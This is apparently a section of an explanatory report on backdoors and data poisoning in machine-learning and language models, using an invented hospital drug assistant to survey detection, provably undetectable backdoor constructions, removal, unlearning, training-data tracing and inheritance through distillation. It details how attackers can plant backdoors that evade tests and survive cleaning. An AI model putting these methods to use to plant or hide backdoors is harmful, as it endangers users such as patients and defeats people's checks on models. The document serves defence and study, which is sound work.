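The US intelligence research agency IARPA reached a similar conclusion after running a competition for backdoor detectors. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) compares two main strategies. Looking for statistical oddities in the weights is fast and works best on small models. Searching for the trigger takes more computing power but was arguably the most successful method, especially as models grew. The report describes large language models as an unsolved problem. It came out in January 2026, shortly before Microsoft's scanner, which makes real progress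 on detecting triggers that are fixed strings but does not solve the problem of detecting triggers based on meaning.

Reese and colleagues also found "natural" trojans, which nobody had planted. A model whose training images always show cows on grass may learn to treat grass as a sign of a cow, and an attacker can exploit that shortcut like a planted trigger. A scanner's alarm therefore doesn't prove that anyone attacked the model, but the hospital would have good reason to reject it either way.

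### Backdoors that no practical test can find

In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved that some backdoors escape any test that runs in a reasonable time. In their example, a supplier trains a classifier that decides on loans for a bank, and keeps a secret key. The supplier then sells applicants a tiny change to their application, such as a different last digit in the amount, that guarantees approval. The bank's random checks show only that the model works on typical applications.

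One construction can add a backdoor to any classifier. The attacker adds a step that checks whether one part of the input is a valid digital signature for another part. Ordinary inputs almost never contain a valid signature, so the model behaves normally on them. The attacker can use the private key to change small details of an input so that it contains a valid signature, and the hidden step then overrides the model's answer.

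Without the key, finding even one input on which the original and backdoored models differ is as hard as forging a signature, so no practical number of canary queries will find one. The proof assumes only that one-way functions exist, meaning functions that are easy to compute but hard to reverse, and digital signatures already depend on that assumption. However, someone who examined the weights might notice the added step, because this construction isn't designed to hide it.

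The second construction hides the backdoor even from a tester who has all the weights and the training data, but it covers only simple networks with one hidden layer. The attacker uses the agreed training program and data and tampers only with the random numbers, which contain a pattern that looks random to anyone without the key. An attestation that correctly named the data and code would not expose this attack, so the customer would have to supply the random numbers or verify their source.

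*Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (2026) notes that this second proof does not extend to pretrained models with many layers. Other researchers have extended undetectable backdoors to language models, but their method depends on a form of program scrambling that is still impractical. *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026) adds that one version of the 2022 construction gives its planter no real advantage, because anyone can efficiently find equally strong alterations without the key.

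Bogdanov and colleagues proved a stronger result for a restricted class of deep networks. The first layer must use fixed random weights to compress n input numbers into m, and the later layers must not stretch or shrink differences too much. The inputs must be whole numbers from a limited range. Under these conditions, a tester with unlimited computing power can distinguish the backdoored network from one without a backdoor with an advantage of at most about √(m/n), ignoring some slowly growing factors. With 10,000 inputs compressed to 100 numbers, that limit would be roughly 0.1.

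The backdoor key in this result instead lets the attacker change an input greatly while hardly changing the output, so a system that compares images could treat two very different ones as nearly identical.

| Construction | Models covered | What the tester can examine | Assumption behind the hiding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digital signatures (2022) | Any classifier | Answers only | One-way functions exist |
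| Altered random numbers (2022) | Certain networks with one hidden layer | Weights and training data | Certain problems about lattices, or about patterns hidden in noise, are hard |
| Random first layer (2026) | Deep networks that meet the three conditions | All the weights | None, though the proof that only the key holder can use the backdoor relies on cryptography |

All three constructions need an attacker who controls training, such as a malicious model publisher. A volunteer who adds false answers to a dataset doesn't have that control. Goldwasser and colleagues think backdoors planted through poisoned data probably wouldn't meet their strict definition of undetectable, because methods such as spectral signatures can find traces of them. But subtle poison can still evade existing filters.

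Someone also has to submit the altered input. An attacker can do this easily at a bank, where applicants write their own applications. At the hospital, doctors write the questions and would almost never produce a valid signature by accident, so the attacker would need another way to get text into the assistant.

### Removing a backdoor without finding it

A defender may be able to remove a backdoor without knowing whether there is one. In *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024) compare this to handwashing, which removes unseen germs and does no harm if there are none.

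Their approach builds on an older method for correcting faulty programs. Suppose a program adds numbers from 0 to 99, starting again at 0 after 99, and is wrong on a random 15% of inputs. To add 17 and 25, the user picks a random number, say 40, and asks the program for 17 + 40, which is 57, and 25 − 40, which is 85. The user then asks for 57 + 85, which gives 42, the correct sum. Each of these questions is random, so an error planted at 17 + 25 does no harm. All three answers are right about 61% of the time (0.85³). If the user repeats the process with 101 random numbers and takes the most common result, that result is right about 99% of the time.

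The same idea works for a model if the true answers follow a simple pattern. Suppose the correct dose of a drug rises linearly with weight, and a backdoor makes the model give a dangerous dose for a patient of exactly 70 kg. To estimate the correct dose for that patient, the defender asks the model about randomly chosen weights. If it recommends 500 mg at 50 kg and 600 mg at 60 kg, a straight line through those points gives 700 mg at 70 kg. The defender repeats this with other pairs of weights and takes the median estimate, which a few bad answers barely affect.

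Goldwasser and colleagues proved that this works for models with many input features, and that the number of questions doesn't grow with the number of features. Errors do grow, so with 100 features the basic method requires the model's usual error to be 2,000 times smaller than the error the user will accept. A better version reduces this growth if the errors in the true data are random rather than malicious.

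Methods also exist for answers that follow a polynomial, and for some yes-or-no questions, such as those a shallow decision tree can answer. For the yes-or-no questions, the methods can produce a clean model instead of correcting one answer at a time.

The guarantees require that the true answers follow the assumed pattern and that the model is accurate on average. The defender can check the accuracy with a modest number of correctly labelled examples, but usually has to assume the pattern. Drug classes have no such pattern, because nobody can calculate the class of amoxicillin from the classes of two randomly chosen drugs. Nobody has shown how to apply the method to a general language model.

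A simpler defence is to add random noise to an input several times and average the model's answers. Goldwasser and colleagues found in 2022 that this can neutralise alterations smaller than the noise. An attacker who knows how much noise the defender uses can prepare a larger alteration. The 2024 paper adds that a malicious trainer can corrupt the answers to all the inputs near a chosen one, so averaging them also gives a wrong answer.

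Further training on clean data may not remove a backdoor either. The 2022 paper shows how to rewrite any neural network, with one extra layer, so that the usual training steps leave it unchanged. A customer might notice that the training had no effect, but could not use it to remove the backdoor.

Some practical defences make a model forget what it has learned. Reese and colleagues describe one called SEAM, which first retrains a model on clean examples with random labels until it loses both its normal skill and any backdoor, then restores the skill with a small set of correctly labelled examples. SEAM did better than other defences in tests on images and text, and the defender doesn't need to know the trigger. But they still consider complete removal unsolved, because a defender who has reduced the threat cannot be certain that nothing remains.

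## What can be repaired once a source is found to be compromised?

Suppose a pharmacist at the invented hospital questions a warning against azithromycin. Three months ago, someone with a stolen password added a false axiom to the drug ontology stating that azithromycin is a penicillin, and removed the axiom that amoxicillin is one. In the same week, new accounts added dozens of false answers to the volunteers' question-and-answer site. The hospital's engineer copied the site a month later and fine-tuned the current model on the copy.

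The hospital can correct the ontology and derive its conclusions again. It can't delete the false answers from the model in the same way, because training has spread their effect across the weights.

### The order of response

1. **Find everything affected.** The hospital lists every system that loaded the altered releases or uses the fine-tuned model. It saves copies of the releases, dataset, model and logs, because it will need them to work out which past answers were wrong.
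2. **Stop using it.** The hospital switches the assistant off immediately, without waiting for the list to be complete, and doctors use an independent drug reference.
3. **Remove the cause.** The hospital restores the last good ontology release and replaces or repairs the model. It also confirms that the attacker can no longer write to either source, because someone may use a compromised account again, as happened in the Microsoft case.
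4. **Check past decisions.** Staff look for patients whose treatment may have depended on a wrong answer.

A customer who uses a model through a provider's online service may be unable to restore an earlier version. Cesarano and Monperrus point out that the provider controls which versions exist and may have withdrawn the earlier one.

### Withdrawing an axiom and what depended on it

Many systems save their conclusions to avoid deriving them again for every question. If someone withdraws an axiom, the saved conclusions that depended on it remain. Truth maintenance, a technique AI researchers developed in the 1970s, solves this by recording which premises support each conclusion.

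One version stores every justification (minimal set of supporting premises) alongside the conclusion. Let *a* be the false axiom about azithromycin and *r* the hospital's rule about penicillin allergies. Two patients have warnings against azithromycin:

- Patient 12 is allergic to penicillin (fact *p*). The warning has one justification, {*a*, *r*, *p*}.
- Patient 31 is allergic to both penicillin (*q*) and azithromycin itself (*s*). A second rule, *t*, covers direct allergies, so the warning has two justifications, {*a*, *r*, *q*} and {*s*, *t*}.

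When the hospital withdraws *a*, the program deletes every justification that contains it. Patient 12's warning has no justifications left, so the program withdraws it. Patient 31's warning stays because it still has the justification {*s*, *t*}.

A version that stores less records only the immediate reason for each conclusion, but it has to handle circular support. If the ontology states that two names refer to the same drug, classifying either name as a penicillin can support classifying the other as one. A program that only checked whether each conclusion still had a reason would keep both classifications after the original axiom was removed. The program has to trace the reasons back to premises that are still in the system.

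A conclusion may have a huge number of justifications, so the hospital might prefer to delete all its saved conclusions and rerun the reasoner. The records would still show which past warnings depended on the false axiom.

The records would not show the missing amoxicillin warnings, so the hospital has to restore the deleted axiom before it runs the reasoner. Rules with exceptions need further records, because a warning may depend on the absence of a statement that the drug is safe. The program has to recheck those warnings whenever someone adds or withdraws such a statement.

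### Decisions and copies outside the store

Truth maintenance changes only the conclusions in its own store. It can't undo a prescription, correct a discharge letter, or update a research database that copied the hospital's drug classes last month. The assistant's saved replies are a particular risk because the engineer might later use them as training data and teach the next model the false answers.

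To find past answers that need checking, Cesarano and Monperrus recommend tagging each response with the versions of the model, prompt template, search index and settings that produced it. They report that mainstream software for running models does not yet do this. With these tags, the hospital could find the affected questions, rerun them through the reasoner with the restored ontology, and send pharmacists only the cases where the conclusion changed.

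The hospital can look for missed amoxicillin warnings without the assistant's logs, by listing every penicillin-allergic patient who received amoxicillin in the past three months. The false azithromycin warnings are harder to follow up. A doctor who heeded one may have chosen a less suitable drug, and the prescription probably doesn't record why.

### Retraining from a clean checkpoint

The attacker altered only the fine-tuning data, so the pretrained model that the hospital originally downloaded is a clean checkpoint (a saved copy of a model's weights). The hospital can afford to fine-tune it again on about 20,000 questions. If the attacker had poisoned the pretraining data, the hospital would have to switch to another model.

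Retraining works only if the new training data is clean. *Corrective Machine Unlearning* reports experiments in which researchers manipulated 1% of the training data. Removing 80% of the manipulated records before retraining was not enough to remove the harm. Schoepf and Foster (2024) explain in *Potion* that the new model learns the trigger from the poisoned records that nobody identified. If the attacker added 90 false answers and the hospital found 80% of them, 18 would remain. Souly and colleagues needed about 20 poisoned examples to plant a backdoor at their highest learning rate.

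The hospital can recover without identifying every false answer, by using a copy of the dataset from before the attack or by discarding everything added or edited since. Either way, it gives up three months of genuine corrections, which is a small loss.

If the engineer wants to keep some recent answers, training a test model on the suspect ones alone could wrongly clear them. Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026), in *Homeopathic Learning*, found that a small set of poisoned examples may fail to teach a backdoor by itself but teach it reliably when mixed with clean examples of the same task and format. The clean examples help the model identify the trigger as the feature that goes with the planted behaviour. A better test compares a model trained on the full dataset with one trained on the same data without the suspect answers.

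### Training the compromised model further

The engineer could instead continue training the current model on clean data. In earlier experiments, the results of this ranged from near-complete removal of a backdoor to almost no effect. In *Malice in Agentland*, a web agent kept its backdoor after further training on its original dataset with the poisoned examples removed, much as the engineer would do. The agent initially improved at its ordinary tasks, so rising test scores would not be evidence that the repair had worked.

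### Machine unlearning

Machine unlearning changes a trained model so that it behaves as if certain records had never been in its training data, using less computation than retraining. In *Machine Unlearning Fails to Remove Data Poisoning Attacks*, Pawelczyk, Di and colleagues (2024) tested eight methods under generous conditions, giving each one the exact list of poisoned records and up to 10% of the computation used for the original training. They tested the methods on two models, an image classifier trained on 50,000 small photographs and the language model GPT-2 (355 million weights), fine-tuned on 25,000 film reviews.

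No method matched retraining against every kind of poison. In one experiment, 1,250 poisoned images reduced the classifier's accuracy to 69.6%. Training it further on the clean images raised accuracy to 86.7%, compared with 89.2% for retraining, but this usually failed against poison that made the classifier mislabel particular photographs. Another method, which reverses the training steps for the poisoned records, left the classifier with 10% accuracy, no better than guessing among ten classes.

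A common test of unlearning is whether an outsider can still tell that a record was in the training data. Most of the methods did well on this test. Pawelczyk and colleagues then used a more sensitive one. They had added known random noise to some training examples, and after unlearning they still found traces of it in the model's responses.

Pawelczyk and colleagues suggest two reasons for the failures. Poisoned records move the weights further than ordinary records do, so a small amount of computation can't move them back. The poison also moves the weights in directions that training on clean records hardly affects. Experiments on simple linear models supported both explanations, but the researchers did not confirm them in large language models.

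Other tests are less discouraging. *Corrective Machine Unlearning* reports that a method called Selective Synaptic Dampening removed a simple image backdoor when given only 10% of the manipulated records. The method shrinks the weights that matter much more to the known poison than to the remaining data. Schoepf and Foster's version reduced the average loss of accuracy from 5.68% to 1.41%. But the original method did not fully remove the poison in tests by Pawelczyk and colleagues. *MUBox* (2025) likewise found that results depend heavily on the type of attack and its setting.

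Recent work tries to remove backdoors with unknown triggers. Bouger, Lasnier and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization*, used six language models with up to 8 billion parameters and eight backdoors, each triggered by three unusual words. To remove one backdoor, they trained the model for 20 steps on web text in which 1% of the samples contained that backdoor's trigger followed by ordinary writing. In an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, removing the backdoor that switched the output to German also suppressed the ones that switched it to French or changed its capitalisation. Training on the same kind of text without triggers had no effect.

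A defender could therefore plant a backdoor and then remove it, hoping to remove an attacker's backdoor too. *BackFlush* (2026) uses a similar procedure, but had to abandon the simplest form of unlearning because it damaged the model. In Bouger and colleagues' tests, backdoors that produced a fixed sentence mostly survived the removal of other kinds. All eight triggers consisted of three odd words in a row, so the models may just have learned to ignore that pattern, and a backdoor triggered by an ordinary drug name might well survive.

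For the hospital, retraining from the clean checkpoint is easier to trust than any of these methods. Unlearning would be more useful to a company that had found poisoned examples in its pretraining data and could not afford to repeat pretraining.

### Tracing a bad answer to its training records

The hospital would also like to know which records taught the model a particular false answer. Removing each record in turn and retraining would show this directly, but it would take 20,000 training runs. Most practical methods estimate the effect from gradients, which describe how a small change to each weight would alter some quantity. Let B measure the bad behaviour, such as the probability of the false answer, and let ℓ(z) be the model's error on record z. Training on z once more, with step size η, changes B by about

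−η × (∇B · ∇ℓ(z)),

where ∇ means the gradient and the dot measures how far two gradients point the same way. The records with the highest scores are the main suspects.

These scores can be very poor at finding backdoor data. In *Where Did It Go Wrong?*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned three language models with 7 or 8 billion parameters on data that included poisoned records, then traced the triggered outputs back to the training data. Only about 2 to 10 of the 100 records that each gradient method ranked highest were poisoned, roughly what a random selection would give. For their own method, the average was at least 99.9 out of 100. It compares the model's internal representation of each prompt, and the change to that representation needed to start the answer, instead of gradients for billions of weights. The researchers already had examples of the backdoor in action, which the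 hospital might not have.

Tracing is now fast enough for large fine-tuning datasets. *Follow the Gradient* (Reddy, Abbas and colleagues, 2026) reports processing 939,343 examples in about an hour on eight graphics cards by using only the last four blocks of the model's layers. The researchers tested the method's accuracy on models that had become broadly harmful after training on insecure computer code. Given one insecure and one secure example, the method ranked the insecure one higher 60% of the time for one model and 87% for another, compared with 50% for guessing. Even at the better rate, an average harmful record in a dataset of that size would rank below about 127,000 harmless ones (0.135 × 939,343). The test was hard because the secure examples closely resembled the insecure ones, but it did not involve planted triggers.

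The effects of changing pretraining data are even harder to predict. *STRIDE* (2026) tested models with up to 1.38 billion parameters, trained on 18.2 billion tokens. At the largest size, an established gradient method's predictions had a correlation of only 0.11 with the real effects of changing the training data, where 1 would be perfect. Some other methods were too slow to finish. *STRIDE* introduces a faster method that outperformed the earlier ones, but the models tested are still far smaller than those most companies use.

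Different tracing methods often identify different records as the source of a false answer. *Which Influence Are We Estimating?* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) shows that their results would differ even if every calculation were exact, because the methods measure different effects. For example, removing a record can have a different effect from giving it slightly less weight. The hospital wants to know which records it must remove to stop the false answer, so it should confirm any list of suspect records by removing them and retraining.

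A sensible first step for the hospital is a plain text search for recent answers that mention the drug in question. *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (2026) notes that keyword search beats gradient methods on some benchmarks and loses on others. Tracing is easier when a model reads documents at run time, because an investigator can change the documents without retraining the model. *Beware What You Autocomplete* (2026) describes a method that gives the model different subsets of the files and records how the probabilities of its output change.

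### Faults in fine-tuned and distilled descendants

Other people may have built models from the compromised one. A fine-tuned descendant starts with the same weights, so it can inherit a backdoor even if its own training data is clean. A distilled descendant has its own weights and learns to imitate the compromised model. It may train on text the compromised model generates, or learn to match the probabilities that model assigns to every possible next token.

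Mansurov, Bolatzhanova and colleagues (2026), in *Selective Transfer through Sequence Distillation*, compared these two forms of distillation. They trained teachers to refuse any request that contained a trigger made of three common words, then distilled them on ordinary prompts without the backdoor examples. The teachers refused 99–100% of triggered requests. The students refused as follows:

| Student | Learned from the teacher's text | Matched the teacher's probabilities |
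|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, 1.7 billion parameters | 3.0% | 69.0% |
| Qwen3, 0.6 billion | 0.0% | 19.0% |
| Gemma, 4 billion | 1.5% | 85.5% |
| Gemma, 2 billion | 0.0% | 56.5% |

These results are for the most effective of four triggers. When the distillation data consisted only of number sequences, no student refused more than 9% of triggered requests under either method.

A fault that doesn't depend on a trigger can pass through text more easily. Mansurov and colleagues also trained teacher models on questions from a science test. Student models trained on those teachers' answers to unrelated prompts raised their average score on the test from 26.3% to 31.1%. A false claim about a class of drugs might spread the same way, although the experiment did not test this.

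The low figures for text are therefore only partly reassuring. If the trigger is the name of a common drug, a medical distillation dataset will probably include questions that mention it. The teacher will then write the false answers into the student's training data, as the teachers in *Malice in Agentland* did when they visited a poisoned page.

### Lineage records

To find the descendants, the hospital needs lineage records, which link each model to everything that went into it. Each record should identify the exact version of every dataset and parent model, and state whether each parent was a starting point, a teacher or one of several merged models. The hospital can then follow the links forward from the poisoned dataset, perhaps to a compressed copy on the ward tablets and a small student model in the ambulances.

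Searching for the original file's hash would miss compressed copies of a compromised model, because compression changes the file. Cesarano and Monperrus note that people often keep using the original model's name for such copies. They also stress that developers have to record a model's training history during training, because nobody can repeat the run exactly to reconstruct that history later.

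In December 2023, the Stanford Internet Observatory identified more than a thousand images of child sexual abuse in LAION-5B. It recommended that developers withdraw models trained on the dataset where feasible. But no software tracked which models were trained on it, so nobody could produce a complete list of them.

Cesarano and Monperrus propose signed lineage statements that would reveal a model's ancestors without exposing trade secrets. They expect companies to resist, partly because disclosure could increase their legal liability, and think regulation or contracts may have to require the statements. The hospital could demand them from a supplier it pays, but it has no contract with the volunteers or the university group.
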